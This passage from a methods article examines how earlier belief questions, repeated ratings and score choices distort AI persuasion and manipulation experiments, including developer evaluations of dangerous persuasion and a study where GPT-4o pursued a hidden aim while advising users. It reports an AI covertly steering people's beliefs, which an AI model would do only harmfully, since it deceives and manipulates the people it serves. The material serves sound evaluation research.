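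The answer options may have added to the difference. McDonald and Hanmer let people choose only whether they favored or opposed the policy, so a participant who wanted to acknowledge a good argument had to switch sides, whereas with a slider she could have moved a few points. But people also chose between two options in Yearsley and Pothos's murder experiment, and asking them more often generally made them less likely to switch. A forced choice alone therefore can't explain the larger effects. Something else must have contributed, such as an apparent invitation to revise.

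People may also have cared less about the topics McDonald and Hanmer studied. In the repeated version of the drug experiment, people who described themselves as strongly liberal or conservative moved by less than 40 points, while less ideological people moved by 50 to 60, a pattern that did not appear in the post-only groups. These results are what we would expect if repeated questions mainly affect people whose opinions are still open. But few Americans are likely to have firm views on importing drugs from Canada either, and repeated questions reduced the effect on that issue in all three of Jordan and colleagues' samples.

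These experiments can't show which difference mattered most, because the two teams' designs differed in all of these ways at once. A new experiment could separate the effects by keeping the arguments the same and separately randomizing the number of questions, the answer options and whether the instructions invite people to change their minds.

### From a survey message to a conversation

A pre-post AI study looks more like Jordan and colleagues' message experiments, while asking for beliefs after each turn looks more like McDonald and Hanmer's repeated groups. Suppose a pre-post study finds that an AI moved people by 8 points. If answering beforehand shrank that effect by exactly the average of 20 percent, people who had not done so would have moved by 10 points. The interval around that average gives a range of 9 to 11 points.

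That range is too narrow for any particular AI study, because it describes the average over a few survey experiments. In the nine comparisons with messages, the earlier question reduced the measured effect by 10 to 56 percent. With reductions of that size, an 8-point effect would have been about 9 to 18 points without the earlier question. Some of this spread is chance, but some probably reflects real differences between subjects and messages.

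An earlier question might weaken the measured effect less in a conversation than in a survey. Ruth spends several minutes discussing the ban, so a question beforehand adds little to how much she thinks about it. The AI can also answer her particular objections, which a one-sentence message about foreign aid cannot. But an earlier rating gives her a definite position to defend in her messages.

More questions make the extrapolation even less certain. If each of Ruth's five earlier answers under turn-by-turn elicitation cut the remaining effect by 20 percent, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 3.3. If only the first answer reduced the effect, the measured effect would be 8 points, and if each new question prompted her to revise her view, it could be more than 10. Powell and Fazio found that the first few answers sped up recall the most, which makes 8 more plausible than 3.3, but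 they measured speed, not persuasion. The survey experiments compared one question with two, or one with three, and none varied the number of earlier questions within the same study.

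## What turn-by-turn questioning has recorded in AI conversations

Moore and colleagues asked people far more questions than the two or three in the survey experiments. Between January and May 2026, they used an online platform they call PersuasionTrace to collect a rating after every message an AI sent.

Participants recruited in the United States first read a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then argued against whichever side they had taken. Participants rated their agreement again after each message and at the end. The researchers limited each message to 300 characters, so in a four-turn chat people read only about 200 words of argument.

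The study covers 255 conversations, each with a different person, in five groups.

| Group | People | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | Four turns on a proposition from an earlier debate experiment |
| Control | 9 | Four turns on an unrelated topic |
| Personal | 106 | Two to ten turns on a real decision of the participant's own, such as whether to leave a job |
| Audio | 24 | Like the standard group, but spoken |
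| Related beliefs | 84 | Four turns on whether social media are making people stupid, with extra questions before and after about connected beliefs |

People in the standard, personal and audio groups moved further toward the AI's side than people in the control group did (p = .002 or lower for each). But the control group had only nine members, and Moore and colleagues filled some groups at different times, so they advise caution in comparing the groups. None of the five groups appears to have chatted without answering questions along the way, so the study can't show how far GPT-5 would have moved people who simply talked to it.

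### Two patterns of movement

Moore and colleagues sorted the ratings of the 84 people in the related-beliefs group with k-means, a method that groups similar cases, and set it to form two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, ending an average of 0.039 closer to the AI's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 people in the other ended an average of 0.437 closer. Most of their movement came early, and they then drifted partway back and settled.

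Moore and colleagues argue that if researchers collect ratings only before and after a chat, an AI that is persuasive throughout could get the same score as one that succeeds because of a few lucky moments.

This is a good argument for measuring when persuasion happens, but a weaker one for measuring the split between the two groups, because a first and a last rating would already have shown that some people moved a long way and others hardly at all. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that total movement largely drives the split. They needed the ratings in between only to find the early rise and the later slide.

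### Why people might move early and then stop

GPT-5 may have persuaded people early. If it opened with its best argument, later messages had less to add. Even if all the messages were equally strong, the belief-adjustment model predicts that each would shift beliefs less than the last. Neither explains the later slide, which perhaps happened because people remembered their own objections as they wrote their replies.

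The ratings would also level off if GPT-5 kept persuading people but they stuck to their last answer. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions "may encourage participants to stabilize responses." The murder experiment gives this some support, since people who judged the suspect more often were generally less likely to change their verdict.

Ruth's invented ratings of 45, 55, 58, 57, 56 and 56 fit two explanations. If the persuasion ended after the second message, someone like her who answered only at the end would also say about 56. If she was holding to her earlier answers, that person might say 65. A wish to match her previous answer wouldn't explain why she dropped from 58 to 56, but a pull toward her first answer might.

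Some early movement could come from learning to use the slider. A person who mostly agrees might choose 80 at first, then settle on 70 when asked again. Because GPT-5 argued against her initial side, this correction would look like 10 points of persuasion followed by stability. In *Continual Response Measurement*, Baggaley cautioned that the quality of continual ratings depends on how complex the task is and how well people cope with it, though rating one sentence on a slider is about as simple as such tasks get.

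The control group also makes it unlikely that learning to use the slider explains most of the movement. Its members used the same slider equally often, but the published test statistics imply that their changes from first to last rating varied only about a third as much as those in the personal group. This figure is rough because there were only nine people, but if practice with the slider often moved ratings by 40 points, their changes should have varied more.

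Participants could also easily guess what the study was about, because the researchers told them they would have a persuasive dialogue and rate the proposition after each message. An obliging participant might change her rating after the first message, once the AI's side was clear, and then feel she had done enough. Someone who dislikes being steered might refuse to change her rating at all. Guessing the study's purpose could therefore produce both patterns that Moore and colleagues found.

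These explanations make different predictions about the control group and about people who give a rating only at the end.

| Reason for the early movement and later stability | Control group's ratings | People who answer only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 persuaded people early | Stay level | End in about the same place |
| People held to their last rating | Stay level | End closer to the AI's side |
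| People learned to use the slider | Also shift early | Show about the same treatment effect |
| Repeated questions led people to oblige the researchers | Stay level | End further from the AI's side |

A larger control group could therefore test only the slider explanation. To tell the other explanations apart, researchers would need to ask participants fewer questions, for example by asking each person once at a random point in the chat.

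### Groups formed by the outcome

The two patterns may also be partly a product of the method Moore and colleagues used to find them. K-means divides people into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if no gap separates them. If people's total movement followed a single bell curve with an average of 24 points and a standard deviation of 25, splitting it at the average would give two halves that averaged 4 and 44 points, almost exactly the figures in the study. Yet the most common result would be a move of about 24 points, which fits neither pattern. The two averages alone are therefore weak evidence that there are two distinct groups of people.

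Average curves can also have a shape that no individual's ratings have. Suppose four people each move 40 points once, two of them after the first message, one after the second and one after the third. Their average total movement is 20 points after the first message, 30 after the second and 40 after the third. The average looks like gradual persuasion, although each person changed their mind in a single step.

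Starting positions probably contributed to the split too. Of the 84 people, 54 first rated the proposition at 65 or higher, so GPT-5 argued against it. Those who agreed more at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot (p = .003), perhaps because their ratings had further to fall.

People who received more emotional appeals were also more likely to be in that group (p = .04). This might help explain how an AI persuades, but it is only a correlation. GPT-5 responded to what people wrote, so someone already warming to it may have prompted more emotional messages. Among the 32 people in the standard group, emotional appeals had no detectable association with movement.

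All these curves come from people who had answered extra questions about related beliefs before the chat. Judd and colleagues' experiments suggest that questions about one issue can make answers on a related issue more extreme. The 84 people may therefore have started the chat with somewhat altered views, even compared with others in the same study.

### Simulated people based on the curves

Any distortion in the human ratings could also affect research that involves no human participants. Moore and colleagues built a simulated person on whom researchers can test persuasive AIs. It tracks several connected beliefs and adjusts the probability of each after every message. A language model read conversations one at a time, along with the ratings, and scored how human the person being persuaded seemed. The simulated person averaged 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model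 playing a person 65.

The choice of simulator changed which AIs looked persuasive. One of the six persuaders was a simple program that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. It ranked second when the simulator was the ordinary language model but last with the new simulator, which is a good reason to want simulators that respond as people do.

However, the people in this comparison had all answered a question after every message. If those questions made their beliefs settle early, a simulator that matches them will also show beliefs settling early. Researchers who used it could underestimate how far a persistent AI would shift the beliefs of someone chatting without being questioned.

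### Continuous ratings of televised debates

Researchers made the same argument for frequent measurement long before chatbots. *Real-Time Response Measurement in the Social Sciences*, a 2010 book, points out that asking viewers about a whole debate afterwards can't show which parts of it shaped their judgment. The alternative is to have them rate it continuously as they watch.

*Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier, 2013) traces continuous rating to the 1930s, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues gave listeners one button for good impressions and another for bad ones. Many later researchers used dials. Continuous ratings can correct mistaken guesses about what moved an audience. When Chancellor Gerhard Schröder declared his love for his wife during a German election debate in 2005, viewers' second-by-second ratings showed no particular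 reaction, although many commentators thought the remark had strongly affected the audience.

A dial stays where the viewer leaves it, so each reading depends partly on the previous one. If a viewer turns it up for a good answer and then forgets about it, it keeps registering approval. A button, by contrast, records only presses. In an AI study, a slider that opens at the person's last answer would work much like a dial. Resetting the slider to neutral would remove the visible reminder of that answer, though people might still remember it.

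Maier also describes two experiments on whether the devices affect the people using them. Students watched about six minutes of excerpts from a 2009 state election debate in Schleswig-Holstein. Some used a dial, some used buttons and some just watched. In the first experiment, with 67 students, the candidates spoke without interruption, and the devices caused no problem. In the second, with 91 students, the candidates argued fiercely, and those using either device remembered less of what was said.

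The students didn't seem to notice the distraction. On average, both dial and button users disagreed that operating the device had distracted them, even in the heated debate. Asking participants in an AI study whether the ratings distracted them could be similarly uninformative.

These experiments measured memory, so they don't show whether using a dial changed viewers' later opinions of the candidates. It plausibly could, since people may be less influenced by arguments they didn't take in. Distraction is probably less of a risk in a text chat, where people can finish reading a message before they rate anything. But people who repeatedly rate their own beliefs commit themselves to more than viewers who rate a candidate's performance moment by moment.

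Researchers have since moved the method out of the laboratory. *Validity and reliability of virtualized RTR measurement* describes collecting the ratings online from people watching debates in natural settings. This viewing is more realistic, but viewers still have to rate what they see.

### Following opinions without interrupting the chat

Two AI studies tracked people's opinions over a conversation without asking for ratings while it was happening. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. Afterwards, participants saw the conversation again and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote each of their messages.

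Among participants who talked only with the persuading AI, acceptance rose early and then leveled off, with no significant change from the third turn to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth. These participants gave no ratings during the chat, so ratings couldn't have caused the pattern. This gives some support to the view that persuasion really can happen early. But participants reconstructed their past opinions after they knew how the conversation had ended, and they may have remembered a tidier progression than the one they went through.

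In other conditions, a second AI took part as a fellow listener. In two of them, it began as a skeptic and gave in on the third turn. Participants' acceptance jumped on that turn in both, but not in a third condition where the second AI never gave in. Getting used to a rating scale can't explain a jump that depends on what happened in the conversation. However, participants could see where the second AI gave in as they rated their messages, and may have assumed that they had changed their own minds at the same time.

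A turn-by-turn study could use the same idea by randomly varying when each person sees the strongest argument. If ratings jumped whenever that argument appeared, learning to use the slider could not explain the jump. The earlier questions could still have made the jump smaller.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues asked people for ratings only before and after a debate, and used the transcripts to track changes in between. They recruited 266 people, about two thirds of whom debated GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model instructed to take the opposite side on one of 50 controversial topics. Another model, GPT-4.1, then compared each person's successive messages and judged whether their position had changed.

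These changes also became rarer as the debates went on, with the share of messages showing one falling by about 1.6 percentage points per turn. Two studies that didn't ask for ratings during the chat therefore found a similar leveling off, so repeated questions are less likely to be the only cause of the pattern in PersuasionTrace.

The transcripts allow other explanations, however. Only people who kept talking contributed to the later turns, and they may have been the most determined to defend their views. GPT-4o also moved toward participants' positions, so people may have faced less opposition in later turns. On a 5-point scale, the standard chatbot ended on average 1.2 points closer to the participant's side, and a version given personal information about the participant ended 1.5 points closer. Weaker opposition is less likely to explain the results in PersuasionTrace, because Moore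 and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to argue only for its assigned side without hedging.

The debates also had little effect overall. People who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by an average of 0.87 points in either direction, which was not significantly different from the 0.75 points among people who only read an opposing statement and could search the web (p = .48). The transcripts may therefore show people trying out positions during a debate more than lasting changes of mind.

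### Repeated ratings in other AI studies

Other researchers have asked people to restate their positions, but less often than every turn. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants had three conversations with an AI, each on a different topic, and answered a questionnaire before and after each one. Participants were also told to explain where they stood before ending the chat, even if their opinion had not changed. This one restatement, given in their own words during the conversation, gave them a position to match in the questionnaire that followed.

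In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss the same subject with an AI once a week for four weeks. After each chat, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100. The researchers found what they call inertia in these ratings, which they interpreted as a sign that people remained anchored to their first opinions.

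The study's procedure could have contributed to that inertia. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their position and later rated their conviction four times. Someone who has defended a view in writing and rated their conviction as strong in the first week has some reason to rate it as strong again in the second. A week is long enough to forget an exact rating, so commitment to the view seems a more likely cause than memory.

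Researchers also still use the simpler pre-post design to study manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people asked GPT-4o for practical advice without knowing that it had a hidden aim in some conditions. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Asking about that belief after every message might have made them suspicious of the advice. PersuasionTrace didn't have this problem because its participants already knew that the conversation was meant to persuade them.

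None of these researchers randomly varied how many times people gave their opinion. Comparing results across the studies can't isolate the effect of repeated questioning, because the studies also used different AI models, topics, rating scales and conversation lengths.

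## How earlier questions enter the score of a manipulation evaluation

AI developers have begun to run persuasion experiments on their own models and publish the results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some of the results had already appeared in the model card, the developer's description of a new model. Such an evaluation reduces thousands of answers to a few scores, which readers may compare with a danger level, another model's scores or those from an earlier study. How much an earlier question distorts these scores depends on how researchers calculate them.

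### What cancels in each kind of score

The simplest score is the average last answer in the persuasive group minus the average first answer, with no control group. It has three parts:

change score = tau(post-only) + design effect + change in a control group on the same schedule

In the invented study of the car ban, the change score is 10 − 2 + 3 = 11. Subtracting people's own first answers removes lasting differences between them, so it doesn't matter if Ruth has always been warier of car bans than her neighbor. The design effect and the control group's change both remain, but they can offset each other. If the control group's answers had happened to rise by 2 points instead of 3, the change score would have been exactly 10.

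A second kind of score subtracts the change in an equally questioned control group, which removes the third part:

controlled score = tau(m) = tau(post-only) + design effect

In the example this is 8, and recruiting more people would make it more precise without bringing it any closer to 10.

The third kind of score compares two studies, A and B, that used different schedules:

difference in scores = difference in tau(post-only) + design effect in A − design effect in B

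The two studies' design effects cancel only if they are the same size. There is little reason to expect this when one study asked people their beliefs twice and the other asked after every message.

### Rankings and alarm thresholds

Suppose one model would shift people's beliefs by 10 points and another by 8 if nobody asked about those beliefs beforehand. The developer delays releasing any model that scores 9 or more. Suppose also that an earlier question shrinks both effects by 20 percent, the average reduction in Jordan and colleagues' survey experiments. That average may not hold in AI conversations.

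| Who answers a question beforehand | Stronger model's score | Weaker model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 8 |
| Everyone | 8 | 6.4 |
| Only people who talk with the stronger model | 8 | 8 |

When everyone answers beforehand, both effects shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking of the models stays the same. The gap between them narrows from 2 points to 1.6, so researchers need more participants to detect it. The stronger model's score also falls below the threshold of 9, so the developer releases it. If only the stronger model's participants answer beforehand, the two models look equally persuasive.

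Whether an alarm is missed depends on where the threshold came from. If the developer had chosen 9 because an older model scored 9 on the same schedule, the threshold would already include the attenuation. The older model's effect without earlier questions would have been about 11 points, and the new model would be less persuasive than the older one. The threshold is too high for scores from this schedule when it comes from a post-only study or from a judgment about how much influence would be dangerous outside a study.

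The ranking is also less certain than it appears in the table, because an earlier question may weaken some models' influence more than others'. The reductions in Jordan and colleagues' message experiments varied widely. If the stronger model lost 30 percent of its effect and the weaker one 10 percent, they would score 7 and 7.2, and the ranking would reverse. This could happen if the stronger model relied on its later arguments and answering early made people resist those arguments most.

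### When the first rating decides which side the AI takes

In Moore and colleagues' study, GPT-5 argued against the side each participant took in the first rating. This gives the AI something to argue about in every conversation, but it also makes random error in the first rating look like persuasion.

People often give slightly different answers to the same question even if their opinion hasn't changed. They may stop the slider in a different place or read a word differently. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's answers that reflects lasting differences in opinion, with random error making up the rest. If nobody's opinion changes, people who gave a particular first answer will on average give this second answer:

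average second answer = group mean + reliability × (first answer − group mean)

If answers have a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.8, people who first answer 80 will average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 the next time, even if nothing influences them. This regression to the mean happens because random error raised more of their first answers to 80 than it lowered to 80, while the errors in their second answers average out.

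People who first answered 80 will average 74 the next time, and those who first answered 20 will average 26. If the AI argues against the proposition with the first group and for it with the second, both changes count as persuasion. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, people start an average of 20 points from the mean. They drift back by a fifth of that distance, so an AI that persuaded nobody would get a change score of about 4 points. This drift could account for some of the early movement in Moore and colleagues' belief curves.

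Regression to the mean largely stops being a problem when the AI's position doesn't depend on the first rating. Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the position in advance, so people who started high and people who started low drifted in opposite directions, and on average the drift neither raised nor lowered the AI's measured influence. It would still distort a before-and-after score for people who initially disagreed with the AI. They estimated that the conversations moved those people by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for everyone. Both estimates are comparisons with the control group, whose ratings also drift back, so regression to the mean should not explain the gap.

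A control group also solves the problem when the AI does argue against the first rating, as long as researchers sort its members by the same rule. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). People who rated their support below 20 talked with either an AI that argued for the proposal or a control AI, and people above 80 with either an AI that argued against it or a control AI. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to an AI arguing for or against.

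Compared with the control AI, the persuasive AI raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points and lowered it among strong supporters by 5.6 points. Support also shifted in the control groups. According to the researchers' statistical model, opponents who started at 0 and talked with the control AI ended at an average of 6.7 (95 percent interval 1.1 to 12.4), and supporters who started at 90 ended at about 87. Without control groups, the persuasive AI would seem to have moved those opponents by about 22 points and those supporters by about 9. Random error probably explains much of the shift in the control groups, since someone who starts at 0 can only move up, but the first question may also have prompted some people to reconsider.

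Splitting people by their first answers can produce the same illusion even when the AI's side is randomly assigned. In a Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an AI that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. Among Carney's supporters who talked with the pro-Carney AI, those who had rated their chance of voting below 100 percent raised it by 5.4 points, while those who had started at 100 lowered it by 1.2. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar fall in Poland to regression to the mean, which would also have produced part of the 5.4-point rise. When they compared Carney's supporters across the two AIs, the pro-Carney AI raised their chance of voting by only 0.5 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

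Regression to the mean doesn't always make much difference. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory each participant believed. The study excluded anyone who rated the theory below 50, so the remaining first ratings were probably a little too high on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4 percent after these conversations and by 1.0 percent after control conversations on a neutral topic. In the second, it fell by 19.4 and 2.9 percent, respectively. A before-and-after score alone would have overstated the AI's influence only slightly.

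The earlier questions could still have had an effect despite these small falls in the control groups. Defending a theory in writing may have strengthened people's belief in it, which would have offset some of the regression to the mean. It may also have made people in the other group more resistant to the AI, and comparing the groups would not reveal that.

### When the AI reads the answers

Costello and colleagues also gave participants' answers to the AI. Participants first described a conspiracy theory and explained what evidence had convinced them. An AI condensed their answer into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 to 100. The persuading AI, GPT-4 Turbo, then received the rating and the written explanation, which served as the participant's opening message. It tried to refute the participant's evidence over three rounds of conversation.

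The first questions were therefore part of the treatment, because the AI needed the answers to identify which theory to argue against. A group that wasn't questioned could not have had the same conversation, so comparing the two groups would combine the effect of answering on the person with the advantage that the answers give the AI. In the invented study, if Ruth writes beforehand that she is worried about deliveries to shops, the AI can address deliveries in its first message. That could make it more persuasive even if writing about the worry also makes her more resistant.

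This arrangement may be partly realistic. Costello and colleagues wanted to simulate a conversation in which someone brings up a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. That person may well explain why she believes it, but she is much less likely to rate her belief from 0 to 100 first.

Hackenburg and colleagues partly separated the two effects. All their participants rated a policy and explained their rating, but the AI received this information in about half of the persuasive conversations. In some experiments, it also received details such as age and party. Across all versions, the information added 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the AI's effect, which was 8.5 points without it. If answering beforehand made people more resistant and so reduced the AI's effect by 2 points, giving the AI their answers would make up for less than a quarter of that reduction.

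The advantage was probably greater in Costello and colleagues' experiments, because their participants chose the subject. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI always had the policy it was supposed to argue about, and it could get people's reasons from the chat.

In Lin and colleagues' Polish election experiment, some participants talked with an AI that did not receive their answers to the earlier questions and was told not to adapt to what they wrote. The gap between the effects of the two candidates' AIs was 1.6 points smaller than the 9.9 points in the standard version, but the margin of error was more than 4 points either way. Both groups had answered questions beforehand, so this comparison doesn't show how answering them affected participants.

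An AI that has someone's ratings can also repeat them. In the Polish experiment, one AI cited a participant's "89/100 chance of voting" as a sign that the participant understood how important the choice was. Such a reminder could make people want to answer consistently afterwards. In a study with a neutral control group, only people in the persuasive conversations would get these reminders, so subtracting the control group's answers would not remove the reminders' effect.

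### The schedules of four evaluations

The table compares four large evaluations, with separate rows for two parts of Lin and colleagues' work.

| Evaluation | People | Asked beforehand | Comparison group | Was any group not asked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | A belief or preference, from 0 to 100 | Read cards that favored one side | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Three ratings of a policy, from 0 to 100, and written reasons | Had a nonpolitical chat, or in some cases read a nonpolitical message | No |
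| Lin and colleagues, elections in three countries | 5,954 | Preferred candidate and chance of voting, from 0 to 100, and in most versions written reasons for the AI | Talked with an AI supporting the other candidate | No |
| Lin and colleagues, psychedelics proposal | 501 | Support for the proposal, from 0 to 100, and written reasons | Talked with a control AI if below 20 or above 80, otherwise with an AI on the other side | No |
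| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | 1,035 | A belief and confidence in it, from 0 to 100 | Talked with an AI that had no hidden aim | No |

Everyone in these studies answered a question first, so none of the studies can show how much doing so affected its scores. The comparison groups also differ so much that the scores would not be comparable even if earlier questions had no effect.

Lin and colleagues' election experiments had no neutral group, so their main result is the gap between people who heard from opposing AIs. A gap of 10 points could mean that each AI moved people 5 points in its own direction. Hackenburg and colleagues would report 5 points for the same influence, because they compared persuasion in one direction with a neutral conversation.

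In the Google DeepMind evaluation, the control group read cards that argued for one side. The evaluation's score therefore measures how much more persuasive the AI was than the cards, and it can be low because the cards were persuasive too. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the AI's weaker results on health, where the cards took the form of focus group reviews and were unusually effective.

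### Flipped beliefs and odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues used the first rating to sort people into two groups, then reported a count for each group rather than an average number of points. Among people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards, they counted how many crossed the midpoint of 50, which they called a flip in belief. Among everyone else, they counted how many moved further in the direction of the arguments. A group that hadn't answered beforehand couldn't be scored either way, because researchers wouldn't know where each person started.

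Attenuation affects a count of flips unevenly. Suppose that, without an earlier question, one person would move from 40 to 52 and another from 40 to 70. If the question shrinks both movements by a fifth, they end at 49.6 and 64, and only the second still crosses the midpoint and counts as a flip. The number of flips falls sharply if many people would have ended just past the midpoint, but hardly at all if most would have ended well beyond it.

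The researchers then compared the AI group with the card group using an odds ratio. The odds of a flip are the number of people who flipped divided by the number who didn't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the AI group divided by the odds in the card group. A shift that cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's doesn't cancel in an odds ratio.

Suppose the AI flips 20 percent of its group and the cards flip 5 percent of theirs. The odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (5/95) = 4.75. If random error moves another 10 percent of each group across the midpoint, the shares rise to 30 and 15 percent. The difference is still 15 percentage points, but the odds ratio falls to (30/70) ÷ (15/85), or about 2.4. Unreliable first ratings can make the AI look less manipulative on this score, even though they made it look more persuasive on the before-and-after scores.

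Akbulut and colleagues also measured behavior, such as whether people would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to support a cause. Researchers could compare these actions between people who had answered beforehand and people who hadn't. But participants acted after giving their final rating and saw only petitions that matched it, so an earlier question that changed the rating could also have changed which petition a person saw.

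### Counting change in either direction

*The Hidden Puppet Master* uses another score, the absolute size of each person's change. A rise of 10 points and a fall of 10 points both count as 10, so random errors add to the average instead of canceling out. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8, two ratings from the same person will differ by about 13 points on average even if nobody's opinion changes. In the study, ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero. Some people's beliefs may have changed a lot, but much of the spread could be noise.

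The researchers used this score to test whether automated detectors of manipulative language could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs. Only one of nine measures was reliably related to the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.14. They concluded that detecting manipulation and predicting its effect are different tasks. That may be right, but noise in the ratings would also weaken the correlations even for a detector that recognized influence perfectly.

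They also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the first rating and the transcript. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this success could come from the first rating alone, because people who start near one end of the scale tend to give a less extreme answer the next time. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and there was no persuasion, the formula for regression to the mean would predict changes with a correlation of 0.32 using only the first rating.

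## Designs that ask different people at different times

To measure how an earlier question affects later answers, researchers have to randomly assign when people are asked as well as which conversation they have. This takes more participants, because two people's answers usually differ much more than two answers from the same person.

### Asking only at the end

With random assignment, a post-only study gives an unbiased estimate of tau(post-only), meaning that estimates from many repeats of the study would average to the true value.

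Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, usually preferred this design to a pre-post one and considered it greatly underused. They thought researchers found it hard to give up "knowing for sure" that their groups had started out equal. A first question would also be out of place in some studies. For example, a study of how lawyers' briefs affect a jury shouldn't begin by asking the jurors whether the defendant is guilty.

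The drawback is imprecision. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, give a general formula for the standard error. If half of N people have each conversation and the persuasive one moves everyone equally, it comes to almost exactly:

standard error = 2σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final answers. With σ at 25 points and 1,000 people, the standard error is 1.6 points. Researchers can recover some precision by adjusting for characteristics that predict opinions, such as age and political party. If these characteristics together have a correlation of 0.5 with the final answers, the adjustment cuts the standard error by 13 percent. Survey companies often have this information already, so researchers don't need to ask for it just before the chat.

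The estimate also depends on similar people finishing each conversation. Suppose an AI persuades nobody, but a tenth of the people talking with it get annoyed and leave, and those people rate the car ban at 20 on average. If the whole group averaged 50, the people who stay average 53.3, so the AI seems to have raised support by 3.3 points. If researchers had also asked people before the conversation, they could see that those who left were opponents. In a post-only study, they can only compare how many people left each conversation and whatever else they know about those people.

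A post-only design won't work when the AI's argument depends on the participant's initial view. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), with 12,988 people, the chatbots argued for the same side of an issue whatever the participant thought, so the initial question could have been left out. In another, with 6,157 people, the question was necessary because participants had to say whether they supported a policy, with no neutral option, and the chatbot then argued against their answer.

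Chen and colleagues measured the effect by comparing answers given right after the conversation with those of a placebo group. Everyone in the second experiment had already stated an opinion, so that experiment was not post-only. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes studies that measure change within each person from studies that compare groups. A study that compares groups may also have asked about the belief beforehand, so readers have to check what participants answered before the conversation. AI persuasion experiments with a real conversation and no earlier question about the belief seem to be rare.

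### The Solomon four-group design

The psychologist Richard Solomon published his four-group design in 1949. Its groups cover both conversations, each with and without an earlier question, so the design effect is:

design effect = (P1 − C1) − (P0 − C0)

P and C are the average final answers after the persuasive and control conversations. Groups marked 1 answered beforehand, and groups marked 0 didn't. In the invented study of the car ban, this gives (61 − 53) − (60 − 50) = −2 points.

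The same four averages show that the earlier question raised final answers by 2 points on average, and that the overall treatment effect was 9 points. The 9 is an average of the effects in the two groups, 8 and 10, so it isn't the effect for either the people who answered beforehand or those who didn't.

Estimating the design effect takes far more people than estimating the treatment effect. With N people divided equally among four groups, the standard error of the design effect is 4σ / √N, twice that of the treatment effect in a post-only study of the same size. Detecting a design effect as large as the treatment effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one a fifth as large takes a hundred times as many. In the car ban study, 196 people are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point treatment effect. The same chance of detecting the 2-point design effect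 takes 19,600 people, or about 13,300 if first and last answers correlate at 0.8 and the analysis adjusts the questioned groups for their first answers.

Campbell and Stanley thought the extra information from a Solomon design might not justify "more than double effort." But they pointed out that researchers who use the design in a field learn how often earlier questions matter there, which helps them interpret other studies. That is a good reason to run one large Solomon study of AI persuasion, because it would make the many existing pre-post studies easier to interpret. Jordan and colleagues' 13,163-person experiment has done this for survey messages.

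A small Solomon study can easily mislead if researchers test for a design effect, find nothing significant and then combine all four groups. With 1,000 people, the test would detect the 2-point design effect only about one time in ten, and the combined estimate would be around 9 points instead of 10. Liu and Zhang analyzed a similar two-step procedure for studies in which everyone receives both treatments. In most cases, its confidence intervals contain the true effect less often than they should. It would be safer to decide in advance to take the main estimate from the two groups without a first question, and to report the design effect with its full margin of error.

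The first question could also drive some people away before the chat, which would make the remaining questioned groups differ from the unquestioned ones. Diaz and Rossiter's results suggest this risk is small in short studies. They repeated three political science experiments and randomly gave some participants 3 to 12 extra questions beforehand. In the two single-session experiments, fewer than 1 percent of people dropped out under any schedule. In the third, which had three sessions spread over a week or more, dropout was 13.0 percent without the extra questions and 14.2 percent with them.

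No AI persuasion experiment appears to have used this design. *Emotional Interaction between Artificial Companion Agents and the Elderly* (2016) proposed it for an online game with an AI companion, but the study would have measured players' emotions, and an extra round of the game replaced the earlier question.

Researchers can also randomize when they ask a related question. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, before the chat, all 1,500 people rated how important the issue was to them, which could have made them think about it more. Asking afterwards avoids that, but by then the AI may have changed how important the issue seems. Blackwell and colleagues analyze a compromise in which a random half of participants answer before and the rest after.

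The people who answer afterwards provide an average treatment effect free of priming, and those who answer beforehand provide ratings that the AI hasn't influenced. But no one provides both, so researchers can't calculate exactly how the effect depends on importance. They can only work out a range of possible values, which is very wide unless they assume, for example, that the early question can push answers in only one direction.

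### One question at a random point

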